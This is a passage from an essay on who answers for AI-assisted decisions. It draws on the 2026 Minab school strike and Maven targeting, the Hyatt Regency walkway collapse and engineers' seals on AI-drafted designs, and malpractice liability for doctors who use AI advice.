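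One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. The operators took a light in the control room to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling water. Much of the early blame fell on them, although they had acted sensibly given what the panel showed.

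A targeting officer who sees a description of a building but cannot tell whether anyone has looked at it recently may be in the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no working indicator of the valve's position. But if we call everyone who uses a machine a crumple zone, we excuse people who had the time and information to notice an error and did not bother. An officer who never opens recent photographs that are one click away is in a different position from those operators.

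### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people killed, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Teachers had been trying to send the pupils home because the war had begun. Survivors said a second missile struck within about a minute of the first. According to one account, it hit a prayer room where children had taken shelter.

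The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The school was easy to find out about. It had a website, and a satellite image from 1 December 2025 shows people in front of the walled-off building (reproduced in Amnesty International, 2026, *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*).

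American military investigators provisionally concluded in March that U.S. forces were probably responsible for the strike. It is also fairly clear that the planners relied on bad information about the site. AI's role is less clear, and more than 120 House Democrats and 46 senators wrote to the Pentagon that month to ask about it, Air Force Times reported.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for overlooking changes in the satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. They thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, and that computer vision software might have caught it if somebody had asked it to compare the images. They did not know whether anyone had.

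Bloomberg later reported that Maven had a larger role, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, and retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision.

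These accounts are largely compatible. If both are broadly right, analysts left an error in the records, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and the staff took the recommendation as evidence that the records were correct. But Maven had drawn on those same records, so its recommendation could not confirm them. The role of language models is less clear. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, whereas Summers writes that Maven, running Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets.

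In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (Reuters, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). If so, an old database entry cannot be the whole explanation, because somebody had a specific reason to want the building hit and should have asked who else was in it. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It held that American forces acted recklessly because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Recklessness is worse than negligence because it means taking a known risk. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Rona thinks that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

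The Pentagon had also weakened a safeguard before the war. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme, begun in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the school, and linked this to staff cuts. The specialists might not have found it, but looking for schools near military bases was the kind of work they were employed to do. Whoever removed these specialists may therefore share responsibility for the deaths, even without having seen the target.

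Hardly anyone has answered for the strike in public. The military opened a formal investigation in March and, according to Michigan Public (2026), planned to interview everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. In June President Trump said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school, which does not address the charge of recklessness. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported new demands from Congress in July. By October senior officials were planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg and Common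 Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published it on 23 October, and none of these accounts names anyone the military had disciplined.

The military knows, or could find out, who maintained the records, who reviewed the list and who approved the strike, so this silence is not a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. Software like Maven may even leave better records than tired analysts do, but the families will not get an answer if the people who hold those records choose not to give one.

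### How much time reviewers have

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, because targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their testimony. Whether they are right depends partly on a simple sum:

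minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 60 / targets per hour

According to doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack*, Maven can produce 1,000 target packages an hour, and American forces struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks of the war. The military has not said how many people reviewed the targets, so we have to assume different numbers of reviewers.

| Reviewers on duty | At 1,000 targets an hour | At 6,000 targets in 14 days |
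|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 seconds each | 17 minutes each |
| 20 | 72 seconds each | 67 minutes each |
| 100 | 6 minutes each | 5.6 hours each |

Twenty people working around the clock could have spent over an hour on every target that American forces struck. They could not have kept up with Maven at full speed, and if they had tried, they would have had little more time for each target than the crew of the Patriot battery had. So a high rate of strikes does not prove that reviewers were rushing, and a force can keep them from having to rush by limiting how many proposals it sends them.

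These averages are also generous because they are based on only one reviewer per target and a steady rate of strikes, but the opening day of a war is usually the busiest. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* mentions reports that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack.

But lack of time may not have been the main problem at Minab. The base was the kind of fixed site that planners select well in advance, and the wall around the school had been there for about a decade. Reviewers who looked only at the old description would have found nothing wrong with it, however long they had.

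### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Some officers think people should stay in charge of killing to prevent such failures. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues this for close combat, drawing on a firefight in Afghanistan after which he took the blame for a mistaken order to fire. Soldiers in a ruined street have to judge what people intend. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that AI matches such scenes to statistical patterns without understanding them, and that more data will not solve this. He would let AI inform a soldier's decision but not make it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer civilians and less clutter.

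His own experience is some evidence against this position. Ramos had experienced soldiers, air support and several sources of information that all agreed, and he still got it wrong. He admits that AI might have noticed a contradiction. If so, a commander who wants to avoid killing the wrong people should care how often each method fails, and it is an open question whether humans will always do better in a ruined street. Ramos's argument is stronger for the present, since an enemy who knows what a machine looks for can try to deceive it.

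The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued for the other side. In outline:

1. Soldiers commit many unlawful killings because they are frightened, exhausted, angry or bent on revenge.
2. A machine has none of these feelings and need not fire early to save itself.
3. Engineers could therefore build machines that obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do.
4. If such machines would kill fewer innocent people, armies ought to use them.

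Filler replies that Arkin mistakes consistency for morality, because a machine that doesn't seek revenge cannot recognise mercy either. But this misses part of Arkin's point, since a family whose house a machine correctly spares has no reason to mind that it felt no mercy. Filler's stronger objection is that a machine may follow its rules perfectly and still be wrong in conditions its designers did not expect. For example, behaviour that signals an attack in a city may be ordinary in a village. Soldiers make such mistakes too, but thousands of copies of one program will all make the same mistake.

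Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more accurate AI system, knowingly accepting more civilian deaths in order to feel less implicated, also has dirty hands, so he does not conclude that armies should avoid AI. This seems right, and the same argument favoured letting doctors defer to a better diagnostic system. Robert Sparrow would object that nobody can be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but the objection is weaker against software whose recommendations an officer can check.

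The third and fourth steps of Arkin's argument also leave out the number of strikes. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong target in 2% of them, or 20 times. AI halves the error rate to 1% but speeds up targeting so much that the air force carries out 3,000 strikes. It now hits the wrong target 30 times, although each strike is less likely to go wrong. Albergotti, who expects automation to be safer on balance, shares this worry about errors at scale. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the extra strikes are worth it, because that depends on what they achieve.

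### What an approver needs

One proposal is to exercise human control at an earlier stage. A commander decides what kinds of target a system may attack, where and under what limits, and remains responsible for what it does within those limits even if nobody could intervene at the last moment. Filler says the United States and several allies increasingly favour this approach. It is better than pretending that someone can check a target in 18 seconds, and it can satisfy the tracing condition. But it depends on accurate data. A commander might sensibly permit attacks on IRGC facilities, and a system that stayed within that limit could still destroy a school wrongly recorded as one. For the system to track the commander's reasons, somebody or something has to keep checking that the records are accurate.

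To catch errors in the system's sources, a reviewer needs information from elsewhere. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, 40 of them because the system's database is out of date. A reviewer who consults the same database can catch at most 10, however skilled she is and however long she takes. With recent images, or a colleague whose job is to look for civilians, she might catch most of the other 40. She also needs enough time to examine the evidence and enough training to know where the system tends to fail.

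The reviewing officer also needs real authority to refuse a strike. The drone crew members who told Joseph Campo that a strike "did not feel right" could ask questions and press for a different plan. An officer lacks that authority in practice if her commander treats each refusal as a delay, or if she must justify every refusal but no approval. Summers argues that allied governments should agree, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgments humans must continue to make, and that they should use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up attacks. For instance, software could show a reviewer the date of the newest image and the strongest evidence against a target before showing her the recommendation.

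An army could also test whether its reviewers are really deciding. During exercises, it could add known errors to the target list, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and count how many reviewers approve them. If nearly all of them do, the army would learn, before anyone is killed as a result, that their approval is a weak safeguard.

An approver who had the time and information to check a target properly, but approved it without doing so, is to blame if it turns out to be a school. If she had only 18 seconds and an outdated label, most of the blame belongs to the people who set those conditions. She still owes the families an account of what she did, and she may share the blame if she knew she couldn't check targets properly and kept quiet. But if the officers who designed the process can point to her signature and say that a human made the decision, they have used her to avoid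 their own responsibility.

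## Answering for work one did not do: the engineer's seal

Long before AI, professionals signed work that other people had done. A large building may need hundreds of structural drawings, and the engineer who answers for them will have drawn few herself. Engineering law allows this but specifies what she must do before she signs.

### Before an engineer may seal a drawing

Licensed engineers in the United States have a personal seal, now often a digital image, which they put on drawings, specifications and reports. An engineer may seal only work that was in her responsible charge, meaning work she directly controlled and personally supervised. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), in *Responsible Charge*, says that she must take an active part from conception to completion, either making the engineering decisions herself or having authority over the people who make them.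 Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she had no part in developing them, presumably because the drawings don't show earlier mistakes, such as misreading a soil report when choosing a beam.

Under the Alabama Administrative Code, a client must be able to presume that the engineer he hired is the one providing the service. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. It has removed the word "employee" from its rule, so the test does not depend on whether the engineer employed the people who did the work.

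Sealing unreviewed work is misconduct because the owner, the building inspector and the contractor stop checking when they see the seal. They assume that a competent person has done the calculations. In January 2026 an Oklahoma licensing board heard a case about plans that carried the seal of a firm's former employee. He told the board that he had neither drawn nor authorised them. The board concluded that the seal was fraudulent, and that those responsible had used it knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.

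### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, when two walkways suspended above them fell. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals' ruling in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes the engineering in detail. Hoke (2007), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), gives more of the engineers' side.

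The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof down through both walkways. Each walkway rested on the rods separately, so the connections on the upper walkway held up only that walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

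The change meant that the upper walkway's connections had to hold up both walkways. It may have looked harmless because the roof would carry the same weight either way. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles, the rope carries no more than before, but the upper one's hands carry twice as much.

The walkways weighed 142,000 pounds together, or about 71,000 each. If six connections shared the load equally, the walkways' own weight would have put about 11,800 pounds (71,000 / 6) on each upper connection under the original design, and about 23,700 pounds (142,000 / 6) after the change. The National Bureau of Standards found that the original connections would have had 60% of the strength that the city's building code required, and that the ones Havens built had 31%. The original design therefore also violated the code, though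 it might have held that night, since building codes include a margin of safety. In addition, the failure of one connection would bring down the whole walkway.

Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm G.C.E. International, had put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, an engineer at the firm, ran the project. Duncan said he had expected Havens to design the connections, as fabricators often did. But his drawings looked as if he had designed them himself, and they left out loads that Havens would have needed. When Havens proposed the new rods by telephone, he approved them. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, this approval was conditional on a formal request, which would have led to a final review, but Havens never sent one. Several people then handled the design without catching the error:

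| Person | What he did | What he did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside draughtsman hired by Havens | Worked on the shop drawings, from which Havens would make the steel | Calculate anything for the connection, because he thought an engineer had designed it |
| Technician at G.C.E. | Checked sizes and materials, and asked about the rods' strength and the change to two sets | Calculate whether the connections would hold |
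| Duncan | Told the technician that the change was "basically the same as the one rod concept", and assured an architect that it was safe | Make the calculations needed to know that |
| Gillum | Sealed the structural drawings and approved the shop drawings | Review the design or make sure that somebody had |

Gillum told ASCE that he could not personally oversee everything. He had about ten associate engineers, each supervising six or seven projects, so he was answering for 60 or 70 projects at a time.

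G.C.E. had another chance to find the error. The atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers grossly negligent, defining gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations in 1988. ASCE's conduct committee recommended expelling the engineer whose seal was on the drawings, but its board decided he was only "vicariously responsible" and suspended his membership for three years.

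Gillum's defence resembles the argument for a responsibility gap. He testified that he could not accept responsibility for the shop drawings because he had no authority over the people who made them. The court replied that Missouri law made an engineer responsible for an entire project once he sealed any of its plans, unless he attached a sealed statement listing the documents he was not responsible for. Gillum had not attached one. He could delegate the work but not the responsibility, which the court said an engineer accepts in exchange for the right to practise. The court also treated his refusal to accept responsibility as a fault in itself.

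Gillum was therefore liable for Duncan's failures and also at fault himself, because he had sealed a crucial drawing without making sure that anyone had reviewed it. The court added that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. A third walkway, which stayed up, was highly likely to fail during the building's life. An engineer who seals unchecked drawings for years breaks the same promise even if, by luck, no accident follows.

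### Designs drafted by AI

An AI drafting tool can produce drawings that look finished, and at the Hyatt each person assumed from the look of a drawing that somebody else had done the calculations. NSPE's ethics board considered such a tool in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In this hypothetical case, an environmental engineer's mentor, who used to review his reports, had retired. The engineer used AI to write a report on groundwater contamination and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. He checked the report carefully against professional journals but gave the designs only a cursory look. The client then found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

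The board did not object to AI writing the first draft of the report. The engineer knew the subject and had checked the text much as he would have checked an intern's. But he had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and had left out technical citations. Using AI for the designs was also acceptable in principle, but he acted unethically by sealing them without having had responsible charge.

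This ruling continues the approach the board has taken since 1990, when it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design. The board later considered a CD-ROM advertised as letting engineers who had never designed a highway do so simply by pointing and clicking. It held that an engineer with no experience of such work could not ethically offer it by relying on the CD-ROM.

The ruling is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, the board treats AI's contribution as something the engineer should have disclosed, but it concludes that he had no duty to disclose it unless his contract required it. It is also unclear when checking is enough. NSPE's definition excludes an engineer who only reviews finished drawings, yet the board accepted a report that AI had drafted and the engineer had mostly just checked. Perhaps the difference is that he had observed the site for over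 a year and could judge every claim. For designs, the board wants engineers to set the constraints at the start, challenge what the AI proposes, and understand the result before accepting it.

Licensing boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas board called AI a tool, left responsibility with whoever seals the work, and saw no need for a new rule. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings together the American boards, adopted a similar position in 2025 and called for independent checks of AI's output. Idaho's board sent the NCEES position to engineers in January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that the position was not yet law in Idaho.

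Regulators elsewhere agree. In Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) holds engineers who use AI to their existing obligations. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) supports the "confident use" of AI as long as that use is also responsible and transparent. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves engineers responsible for the final decision.

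All this establishes who must answer for the work, but Missouri law already did so before the Hyatt was built, and still nobody checked the connection. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) are more useful because they specify what the engineer must be able to do. She must verify the data she gives the AI, keep records of its inputs and outputs, answer questions about the engineering decisions, and be able to reproduce the output without AI.

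Taken literally, the last requirement would rule out some good tools. A program might search 10,000 layouts for a roof truss and find one that no engineer would have thought of. An engineer reviewing it could not have produced it herself, but she can calculate whether each member will carry its load, and that is what the people under the roof need from her. The requirement makes more sense if it means she must be able to confirm the result by her own methods. That reading would also give engineers a reason to keep their skills.

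However, AI can produce designs much faster than an engineer can check them. Suppose she needs ten hours to check a small bridge properly and works 40 hours a week. She can honestly seal four designs a week. If her firm's software drafts 40 a week and she seals them all, she has an hour for each and is in much the same position as Gillum with his 70 projects. Responsible charge therefore limits how much a firm can gain from AI, unless the firm also finds a faster way to check designs.

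Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators who find that an engineer used AI should also ask whether it was the right tool, and whether the engineer used it properly, under professional oversight, and accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett recommends that firms start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence before using it on sealed work.

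### Code without a seal

Most software engineers are unlicensed. If a programmer approves AI-written code for a hospital's drug pumps without reading it, his employer can dismiss him, but no licensing board can stop him from doing the same job elsewhere. NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

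Without a licence, programmers have to rely on their own standards and their employers'. *Principles of Responsible Work* (Bach, Bach and Bolton, 2026) proposes that whoever operates an AI agent is always responsible for what it does, whether or not he is watching. "Always" seems too strong, because the paper also says that a responsible person must be competent and prepared, and that the operator must have real power to reject the AI's work, or he is only a moral crumple zone. A programmer whose manager gives him ten minutes to approve 5,000 lines of code doesn't have that power.

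Bach and colleagues also explain why such managers are common. It takes time to use AI responsibly, but AI has to save time to seem worthwhile, so workers look most productive when they skip the checking. If something goes wrong, the manager can blame the worker for bad work, and the worker can blame the manager for rushing him. Licensed engineers face the same pressure, but an engineer who refuses to seal a design can point out that sealing it would be illegal and put her licence at risk, while a programmer can only argue that the code needs more work.

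### Commanders, senior doctors and machines

Commanders answer for what their troops do. The American regulation makes a commander responsible for everything, but criminal law is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by troops under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A machine that bombs surrendering soldiers has not committed one, so a prosecutor would need to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal.

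Senior doctors are in a similar position with trainees. A surgeon who lets a trainee close a wound has watched him work, decides what he is ready for, and can take over. If the wound reopens because he was not ready, she is to blame for letting him try. If he was ready but careless, he deserves most of the blame, but she still has to answer to the patient for it.

Both relationships depend on being able to question the person who did the work and hold him to account. The surgeon can ask the trainee what he saw and why he chose a particular stitch. An engineer can ask a language model why it chose a beam, but its fluent explanation may not describe how it arrived at that choice. She can restrict the model or stop using it, but it has no career to lose and cannot be ashamed. Shame and fear of discipline make a trainee check his own work before anyone else sees it, so someone who supervises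 a machine has to do more checking herself.

A human subordinate also shares the responsibility. Duncan and Gillum both lost their licences. If AI had done Duncan's work, Gillum would have been the only licensed engineer to answer for it. He would have needed more control over the work than he actually had, because nobody below him would have had a duty to get it right.

Machines have some advantages as subordinates. An engineer can test one on a thousand old designs before relying on it, more than any trainee would tolerate. At the Hyatt, a technician asked about the rods, and his superior, Duncan, reassured him. If a program had blocked approval of every connection until someone entered the calculations, Duncan's reassurance would not have been enough.

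### Taking responsibility

In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of American Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine gunners reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. One Ranger was shot, and another nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

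He was partly stating a fact, since he had given the order. He was less clearly to blame, because all his information supported the same conclusion. But by saying it he also told his commander whom to question, and made it harder to leave the snipers to explain themselves alone.

*Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), by the philosopher David Enoch, distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. It argues that we can sometimes make ourselves responsible for something by an act of will, and may have a duty to do so. We are responsible for our own actions whether or not we accept it, and nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves by accepting it. Enoch uses the term "penumbral agency" for the cases in between, which include what our young children do, what our country does, and the consequences of our actions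 that we could not control. An AI tool's error seems to be such a case for an engineer who chose and tested the tool carefully and could not have foreseen the error.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, applies a similar idea to AI, but limits it to answerability. His main argument is an analogy with promises:

1. People have an interest in being owed things and in controlling what others owe them. By promising, we can give them that control.
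2. People harmed by AI have an interest in being owed an explanation, not just in happening to get one, and in deciding whether to insist on it.
3. If the first interest explains why we have the power to promise, the second supports a power to make ourselves answerable.
4. So people who helped to develop or use the AI can make themselves answerable for the harm, before or after it happens.

A stranger cannot do this, because he has nothing useful to explain and his offer might insult the victims. Acceptance is worth most from someone who was close to the harm or contributed heavily to it. Kiener suggests that it can also be a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else can meaningfully answer for it.

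Kiener argues that victims' need for an explanation does not always create a duty to give one, and that even when it does, accepting responsibility can make a vague duty definite. If a friend needs help moving house, you may already owe it to him, but promising to come on Saturday makes that duty more definite. Accepting responsibility is especially useful if, as Kiener later argued, AI leaves many people answerable, because the victims then know whom to ask first.

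For a professional, the important act of accepting responsibility usually comes before the harm. An engineer makes herself answerable for a design by sealing it, so when she says after a collapse that it was her responsibility, she is acknowledging a duty she already had.

### Blame, empty words and the makers

Accepting responsibility cannot make an innocent person guilty. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a senior commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Kiener convincingly replies that blaming a commander who did nothing wrong is a mistake even if she agreed to it. If she did do something wrong, such as sending out the weapons with inadequate rules of engagement, we can blame her without any prior agreement.

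A legal version of the proposal would punish the commander without claiming that she was at fault. Kiener thinks this would be unfair, because the commander would have to accept the risk once, on taking up her post, without knowing what the machines might do. Letting her choose each time would be fairer, but she might refuse and leave the gap open.

The engineer's seal largely avoids this dilemma. An engineer decides whether to seal each document with the work in front of her. If she refuses to seal a structure's plans, the builder should not go ahead, so there is no structure to collapse without anyone answerable for it. This kind of approval works less well for machines that keep making choices after someone has approved them, such as autonomous weapons. It also worked imperfectly in Missouri, where Gillum's seal made him responsible for shop drawings that did not yet exist, though he could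 have disclaimed responsibility for them.

Accepting responsibility can also be an empty gesture. A minister who takes "full responsibility" for a failure and then carries on as before has given the victims very little. Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, separates three things people may mean by taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. When Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel, he assumed an obligation and did not fulfil it. An engineer who seals an AI's design without understanding it has done much the same, because she has promised answers she will be unable to give. North Carolina requires engineers to keep records and be able to answer questions, which is a fair test of whether they meant to take responsibility.

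Relying on volunteers is also a problem because, as Mason (2023) warns in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, preconceptions about gender, race and class distort who is inclined to take responsibility. A conscientious junior may accept too much responsibility while a confident superior accepts none. Professions can reduce this risk by deciding in advance whose seal a document needs.

When a practitioner accepts responsibility for a machine's work, its makers may in practice escape blame, even though in principle one person's answerability does not reduce another's. Missouri's licensing law exempted people who worked for steel fabricators, so the board could not have disciplined Havens's unlicensed staff however careless they had been. Licensing boards mostly have no authority over AI developers either, and Bach and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms leave users to rely on ChatGPT at their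 own risk. An engineer does have some leverage. If a developer will not tell her how it tested a design tool or where the tool tends to fail, she can refuse to seal anything she cannot verify without that information.

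## Dividing responsibility among doctors, hospitals and AI makers

Patients injured by treatment in New Zealand generally cannot sue the doctor for compensation. A public scheme that began in 1974 pays for these injuries, whether or not anyone was at fault. Doctors still answer for their work, because patients can complain to an independent commissioner and a tribunal can bar a doctor from practising. So a profession can stay responsible when someone else pays for its mistakes, as long as somebody can require its members to explain their work and discipline them if the explanation is inadequate.

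American doctors are more exposed to liability because their injured patients mostly have to sue for compensation. They may also have less freedom than an engineer, who can refuse to seal a design she cannot verify. A hospital may require its doctors to use an AI system that none of them chose. Doctors, hospitals and developers are now arguing about who should pay when such a system harms a patient.

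### Following or rejecting the machine's advice

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that the patient was injured as a result. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same situation. A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough, because competent doctors sometimes get diagnoses wrong.

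In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this rule implies for AI advice. Courts compare the doctor's treatment with usual care, so what she did matters more than what the machine recommended. If the patient is harmed, her position is roughly this:

| The AI recommends | The doctor | Is she likely to be liable? |
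|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Follows the advice | No |
| Usual care | Rejects it and does something unusual | Yes |
| Unusual care | Follows the advice | Yes |
| Unusual care | Rejects it and gives usual care | No |

The legally safest way for a doctor to use AI is to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value. Suppose a system correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. If the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient dies, she would probably not be held liable, even though the higher dose would have saved him.

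The standard of care changes as doctors change what they do. Once most competent radiologists use a system, a radiologist who ignores it may be negligent for that reason alone. An AMA brief on state policy treats liability for not using AI as an open question, alongside liability for using it. The standard could change quickly, since 19% of doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey reported no use of AI, down from 34% two years earlier. Outside malpractice law, a federal rule that the AMA opposed also requires doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA's AI principles.

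### What mock jurors decide

Juries often decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, and they may not reason as the table suggests. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

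When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently if she accepted the advice, as one would expect from the law. But when the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Participants apparently gave her some credit for giving standard care and some for following the AI's advice, and in the second case she could not do both.

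Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, looked at missed diagnoses. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had overlooked either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions the AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI made the relevant kind of mistake. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient:

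| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and it rarely misses anything | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but many of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors can reasonably count the AI's finding against her to some extent, because it gave her a reason to look again. But the strength of that reason depends on how often the system raises false alarms, which jurors may not consider unless someone tells them. Suppose a system flags 100 scans and only 10 show a real bleed. A radiologist who rightly dismisses 90 alarms and wrongly dismisses one has done well, but the jury will hear only about the mistake. Telling jurors the error rates helped the radiologist a good deal in the brain bleed case, but in the lung cancer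 case the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts because these participants read short summaries, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Still, in both experiments doctors usually did better when they had agreed with the machine. A doctor who worries about being sued may conclude that agreeing is safer, which would encourage automation bias.

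### When the contract protects the developer

Neither experiment included questions about the company that made the AI. A patient's family sued over a screening tool for heart abnormalities in a wrongful-death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the software developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

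That reasoning is fair if the doctors could tell when the tool was wrong. If they could not, the agreement formally gave them the final decision but not the means to make it well. Patients also have no say in such an agreement. Some contracts go further with an indemnification clause, which requires the customer to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues.

The Alabama case may not be typical. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. It is often still unclear how to divide responsibility among several companies or how to prove that an opaque model was at fault.

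### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA set out its position in four steps between August and November 2026.

The AMA began in August by releasing a framework on the physician's role with the Digital Medicine Society, Owens reported. The AMA lists five enduring responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and training future doctors. It promises that patients will be able to rely on doctors for "accountability that technology alone cannot" provide, and it wants doctors to keep enough independent expertise to provide it. The framework does not settle who pays when something goes wrong.

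On 13 October the AMA published a second framework, for AI agents that take on clinical functions. Azra Bihorac, a physician, discusses it in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Its main principle is that an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by performing well. The AMA accepts a form of licensure for such systems, but a footnote says this means permission to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine. A system might get permission to adjust insulin doses, for instance.

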